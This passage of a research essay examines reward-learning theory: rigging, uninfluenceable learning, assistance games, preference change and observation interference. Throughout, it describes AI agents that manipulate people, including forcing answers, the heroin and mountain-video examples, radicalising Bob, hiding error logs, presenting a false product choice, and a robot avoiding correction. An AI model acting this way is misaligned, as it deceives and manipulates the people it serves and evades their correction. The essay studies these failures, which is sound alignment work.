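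The relabelling matters because a riggable process need not lead to any sacrifice under its original rewards. In the parents example, a small penalty is enough to cause one. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both goals. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because this gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1. Yet asking the father would give a higher reward under either the banker goal or the doctor goal.

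A reader of Armstrong's earlier post on the result, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, restated it in terms of the heroin debate. An agent that gives someone heroin sees their ecstasy and learns that giving it was worth 5 and that asking first would have been worth 7. An agent that asks first hears "no" and learns that asking was worth 1 and that giving the heroin would have been worth −1. Asking is worth 2 more in both cases, but the agent gives the heroin because it expects to score 5 by giving it and only 1 by asking.

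The reader wondered whether the agent could act on its current estimate of the reward and update afterwards. Armstrong answered that the estimate depends on the agent's actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the suggestion can work, depending on how the agent plans. In their example, a robot starts out collecting rocks although its user wants diamonds, and it gets the right reward function if it passes the user. If the robot judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so it passes the user and collects diamonds. This requires the reward function to affect the world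 only through the agent's actions and to score only the state of the world.

### What would the answer have been?

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect that. If they instead specify the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own and put it there. To prevent this, they can specify the one that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

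In general, the designer chooses a default policy d, which the agent need not follow. For each environment, the method works out which histories d would have produced and what the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | η_d, μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) P(R | h, ρ), summed over complete histories h.

This depends on the environment and on d, but not on what the agent actually does. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would have said, and the father's opinion matters only as evidence of hers.

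The paper's appendix gives an algebraic alternative that adds correction terms so that the average goal doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This method achieves only unriggability, and the corrections can produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose one action guarantees goal R and another lets a coin flip decide between R and R′. If the first action is the default but the agent chooses the coin flip, and the coin selects R, the agent's corrected goal is 3/2 R − 1/2 R′, which rewards it for scoring badly on R′.

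Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money one square north of the start is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. A parent answers when the agent enters their square. The standard agent weights the two goals equally until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer defines its goal. The researchers also used her answer as the correct goal when scoring both agents.

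Both agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned.

| Parents' answers, as the agent expects them | Standard agent, by the goal it adopts | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
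| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and takes the money, counting half of the 10 as reward. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

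These figures are calculated from a problem with 36 states, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often trained systems would behave this way. The third comparison also assumes that the mother is right. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The method stops the agent from choosing which authority it learns from, but the designer still has to choose a good one.

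The method also has practical drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer needn't specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, as long as the agent can learn how the user would have responded under the default policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

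### Certain of the wrong goal

A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* argued that this line of mathematics was probably a dead end. The commenter cites their own paper on counterfactual planning, which identifies them as Koen Holtman, author of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). Holtman imagines an agent whose reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this function probability 1 after every history. The agent can't change its goal, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because η can assign the same function to every environment. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

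The example is correct and consistent with the theorems. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that they are judging learning processes, not whether the resulting reward function or behaviour is flawed. In their own example, a child is certain from the start of a single compound reward, worth 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". This goal never changes, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, yet the child goes to the mother for the same reason as the child who rigs the answer. The heroin robot also treated the human's compound reward as a fixed fact.

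Uninfluenceability therefore keeps the agent's goal tied to the facts the designer chose, so the agent gains nothing by trying to change what its goal is. But it may still gain from manipulating people for other reasons, and the designer may have chosen the wrong facts. In the puzzle of the two guards, an AI that asks one at random and accepts the answer has a perfectly good learning process by Armstrong's definition, even if that guard is the liar.

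Holtman thought the definition needed further constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that the agent has no incentive to influence the teacher's state of mind. Everitt and colleagues also found the definition incomplete, because an agent that can't change its goal may still have an incentive to learn it faster, and could forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

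Fixing the goal can also do harm when people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, and without it he goes back to not wanting any. An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out uninterested, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Serving his current preferences at each step is no better. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives +100, so over three or more steps the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could only do nothing.

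## Do assistance games escape the objection?

*When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, May 2017) gives the simplest of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot that works along CIRL lines is with a person and a closed window. The person values having the window closed at 2 and open at 1. The robot can suggest opening it or keeping it shut. It can also suggest watching a video about mountain climbing, which will make the person want fresh air, or looking at the local pollution figures, which will frighten them irrationally. The video slightly but permanently changes what the person wants.

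| Robot's suggestion | What the person does | Value to the person afterwards | Value by their original wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | opens it | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it shut | keeps it shut | 2 | 2 |
| Watch the video | opens it | 4 | 1 |
| Look up the pollution | keeps it shut | 3 | 2 |

The robot suggests the video because it expects a value of 4, and a rough estimate is enough for it to make that choice. The person then opens the window and is glad they did. If the robot had pointed them to the pollution figures instead, they would have kept the window shut and been glad of that. So asking people afterwards whether they approve won't expose the manipulation.

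Armstrong says that by opening the window, the person demonstrates that the video is worth 4, but Taylor's objection to the heroin model applies here too. If both outcomes that can follow the video were worth 3 less, the person would behave the same way, but the video would be worth only 1.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Armstrong discussed versions of this problem with Hadfield-Menell and with Jan Leike, later his co-author on rigging, and reported that neither saw it as a major problem. As he understood it, one of their objections was that the person is behaving very irrationally, so the robot should look for the true value of an open window and notice that the video distorts it. Armstrong replied that people treat "open" and "open after the video" as the same outcome only because they already know that nothing else in the room matters. The robot is still learning which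 features matter, so for it these could be two different outcomes, and one fixed reward function can give them different values. The person's θ can therefore stay constant, as CIRL requires, while the robot still chooses the video.

The second objection was that a robot looking for the true reward should avoid anything that spoils the person's feedback. Armstrong answered that the robot can't tell what spoils feedback without a theory of human error. If it assumes that people never make errors, nothing counts as manipulation. If it assumes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about windows, the person may have wanted the window open all along. Designers would like a theory in which the video doesn't change the true value of an open window. Armstrong thought even this theory was false, because people don't have a complete reward function to discover. He thought a thorough investigation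 would only confuse the robot further.

He would still want the robot to choose that theory, because it fits people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how their own preferences should form and how much each should count. Someone who knew all the facts would say the video added only manipulation. Some researchers expected CIRL to learn this from enough human decisions, because they thought the simplest explanation of those decisions would include the right meta-preferences. Armstrong thought this was possible. He compared it to an intelligent machine working out what "France" means in Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, which it could do because only one thing in the world fits the entries.

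But CIRL learns from individual decisions, and Armstrong wanted meta-preferences to override those decisions, especially in unfamiliar situations. He asked for examples, or a proof that the learning would converge on the right meta-preferences. He also admitted that his own alternative wasn't really defined.

### Shah's narrower claim

The argument resumed in 2020 with Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games with the Berkeley group. Armstrong had written that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an AI needs "bridging assumptions" to get from what people do to what they want. Shah commented that an assistance game has a true reward function by construction, and the AI has a fixed prior over what that function might be. Armstrong read this as claiming that CIRL avoids the need for bridging assumptions, and wrote a long reply. Shah then explained that he had meant only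 that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's own prior.

Armstrong's "cake or death" example helps show what this claim covers. An AI thinks its programmer is equally likely to want cake or death, and it can ask which. Suppose that cake is worth 6 to a programmer who wants cake, death is worth 10 to one who wants death, and the wrong choice is worth 0. In an assistance game, an AI that asks honestly learns what the programmer wants, for an expected value of (6 + 10)/2 = 8. If it forces the programmer to say "death", it knows the answer is uninformative and still considers both preferences equally likely. The best it can do then is choose death, for an expected value of 5, so it asks honestly instead.

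Suppose the designer instead tells the AI to start at 50–50 and adopt whichever goal the programmer names. Asking honestly is still worth 8, but forcing the answer "death" is worth 10. This rule also looks like a prior with an update, yet the AI can rig it. Armstrong agreed with Shah that rigging is impossible when the prior and the updates concern things the AI cannot influence, but he warned that many designs only appear to meet this condition.

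He also had an argument that doesn't depend on rigging. The AI that forces the answer behaves as though it were maximising one fixed compound reward,

I_cake R_cake + I_death R_death,

where I_cake is 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I_death works the same way for "death". This looks like an absurd thing to want, but some rewards of the same form are reasonable. Suppose an AI knows that an operation would help a patient, and may operate only with the patient's consent. The patient's reward then switches between "operate" and "don't operate" according to whether they consent. An AI that expects more reward from the operation will try to talk the patient into it. Whether this is acceptable depends on what counts as fair persuasion and genuine consent, and the formula doesn't specify either.

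Armstrong applied the same reasoning to heroin. Shah had described rigging as the planning part of an AI tricking the part that estimates the reward. But both parts could learn that a person will refuse heroin if asked first and want it if forced to take it first. If the AI assumes that people are rational, both parts can explain this behavior with a compound reward, as in the heroin model. They then agree on using force, and neither has tricked the other. Updating correctly makes this worse, because the AI has to explain how a forced person would behave even if it has never seen one, whereas a cruder system could ignore anything people do under force.

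Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that CIRL lets the person speak up. Armstrong agreed that being able to say "don't give me heroin" made CIRL slightly safer than inverse reinforcement learning. But he thought this advantage would disappear with a superintelligent AI, which could predict when the person would object. It could also learn that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would want to avoid, and exploit a case that nobody had thought to mention.

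By the end, Armstrong and Shah disagreed about much less than Armstrong had thought. Armstrong added a note to his post saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah. Shah agreed that inferring rewards by assuming people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe, and said he had never argued that writing down an assistance game guarantees safety. Shah still distinguished rigging from the other ways maximising a reward can go wrong. The distinction is useful because these problems have different remedies. The forced-heroin case needs a better prior or a better human model.

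### Strawberries and heroin

Shah's largest concession was about people who acquire new preferences. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and correctly says they wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries, so it persuades them to try some. Most people would accept this, but not if the AI did the same with heroin. They also wouldn't want an AI that prevented their tastes from ever changing. Armstrong thought that to a sufficiently powerful AI, arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing, so the designer would have to supply the human judgement that separates the two cases. Shah agreed that assistance games don't come close to addressing this.

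Hadfield-Menell had discussed related problems in the 2021 interview with Filan, though he was answering questions about the CIRL model, not replying to Armstrong. He said θ could represent a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, which might well stay fixed. But its connection to behaviour could then be extremely complicated, and it may be unreasonable to assume that the person knows θ. Alternatively, θ could represent how someone feels from day to day. The usual assumptions about behaviour are then more plausible, but the assumption that θ never changes is wrong.

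Armstrong's criticisms apply to both readings. If θ is welfare, the robot needs the theory of human error that he says it can't get from observation. If θ is how someone feels, the mountain video changes θ itself, which CIRL rules out. Hadfield-Menell accepted that observation has limits. A pattern of brain activity might be someone looking forward to ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that they dislike and can't stop. He said nobody could tell which from observation without a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann also concluded.

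Hadfield-Menell and Lawrence Chan had already relaxed one part of the model in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where people discover their own reward function through experience. If someone has never had tea or coffee, a robot shouldn't assume they prefer the one they choose first, and it can help them find out what they like. This covers the strawberry example if the person would have liked strawberries all along, but not if eating them creates the taste, because the reward function stays fixed. A robot using such a model could mistake a heroin addict's craving for a preference they had always had and only discovered by taking the drug.

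Hadfield-Menell also expected that a robot assisting someone would steer them to some extent. Thinking carefully about what one wants takes effort, so the robot may have to lead someone to believe that the effort is worthwhile before it can learn from their answer. He described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool and didn't claim that building current systems around them would reduce existential risk.

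Russell also co-wrote the work by Carroll and colleagues on changing preferences, in which they call it unrealistic to assume that preferences are static. They cite Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, among other work, for the warning that an AI built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as one reason to doubt that an AI could ever learn a person's "true" reward function.

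One of Carroll and colleagues' arguments expresses the contrast between strawberries and heroin mathematically. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge her. In a second case, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which few people would want. The two cases have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so no rule based only on the mathematics can recommend influence in one and forbid it in the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information.

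Serving a person's original goal doesn't prevent harmful influence either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps him at it even after he finds that he hates the life, which he now values at −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Helping someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher passes, because every version of them agrees that staying stuck is worst. No intervention passes for Diana or Bob, so the AI has to leave them alone. Getting the person to try strawberries would also fail if their present self would rather not. All these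 examples assume that the AI already knows each reward function and how it changes, so they don't address Armstrong's problem of inferring values. They show that a separate problem would remain even if someone solved it.

### Systems trained on approval

Developers train most current AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not by having them play assistance games. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Carroll and colleagues argue that this resembles judging the AI's behaviour by the person's final view, though they admit that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change. Bob ends up rating conspiracy theories 100 if the AI has shown them to him, and being left alone 10 if it hasn't. An AI judged by his final view therefore shows them, even if it can act only once. Armstrong's window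 robot makes the same choice because it also relies on the approval of someone it has changed.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites two experimental studies from 2024, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Williams and colleagues, as showing that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. This evidence supports Armstrong's concern about systems that gain by changing the feedback they receive, but it doesn't test CIRL, in which feedback is only evidence about the reward.

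Earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues, again including Russell, give an example in which an assistance game does better than RLHF. An assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this sometimes reveals that it failed.

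### Interfering for the person's own good

The same work also shows that an assistant with exactly the right goal may have reasons to control what people see. Past analyses of assistance games assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues drop this assumption but keep θ fixed and known to the person. They define interfering with observations as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same immediate effects on the world and the reward.

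Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on their machine. If it can't tell the person this, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. This hides information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference in this broader sense, where the person takes the assistant's whole policy into account.

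That theorem assumes an optimal human, and ordinary behaviour can bring the incentive back. In another example, a person chooses between two computers built around ordinary processors. They care much more about whether a computer has graphics processors, but choosing between these two won't reveal whether they want them. The assistant can make one of the two look like a graphics machine, watch what the person picks, and use the answer when it later chooses on their behalf. If the person picks whichever option looks best, the assistant does best by showing them this false choice. The incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely, but Emmons and colleagues note that real communication takes effort and can fail.

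Human error gives the assistant a further reason to interfere. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells the person which option is better and by how much, while a short summary tells them only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the person always chooses between 0 and an expected 4, and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1, and their average falls to about 3.86, so the assistant gives them the summary.

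They also simulated a choice among five products, running 30,000 trials for each setting. The person and the assistant each had information that the other lacked, and the assistant could hide products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them. As the person became more rational, the downside of hiding products grew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward.

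These results show that a shared, fixed goal isn't enough to keep an assistant from interfering with the person it learns from. But the interference serves what the person really wants, because the assistant has a correct model of how they behave, while Armstrong's robot has a wrong one. The simulation suggests that the two problems could combine, for example if an assistant underestimates someone's judgement and so takes away choices they would have made well.

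### A working assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one, set in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

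Their assistant extends AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching ahead through possible moves, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. In tests on new houses, a simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the plan in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated person took 158 actions. An assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method gave almost no help. In a study with real players, participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

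Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, not on feedback. This is true of deception aimed at better ratings, but the false choice between two computers shows that an assistant can still have other reasons to deceive people. Their experiment answers the practical doubt about whether anyone could solve an assistance game with a realistic number of goals. It also tests part of Armstrong's concern about human models, since an assistant trained with a simulated person then helped real people.

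The house-building game doesn't test Armstrong's concern about manipulation, because the plan is fixed before play begins and nothing the assistant does can change what counts as a correct house. For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues also assume that a person's next action depends only on the plan and the current state of the game. A person whose wants changed because of an earlier suggestion, like the one who watched the mountain video, doesn't fit this model unless the game's state includes that change.
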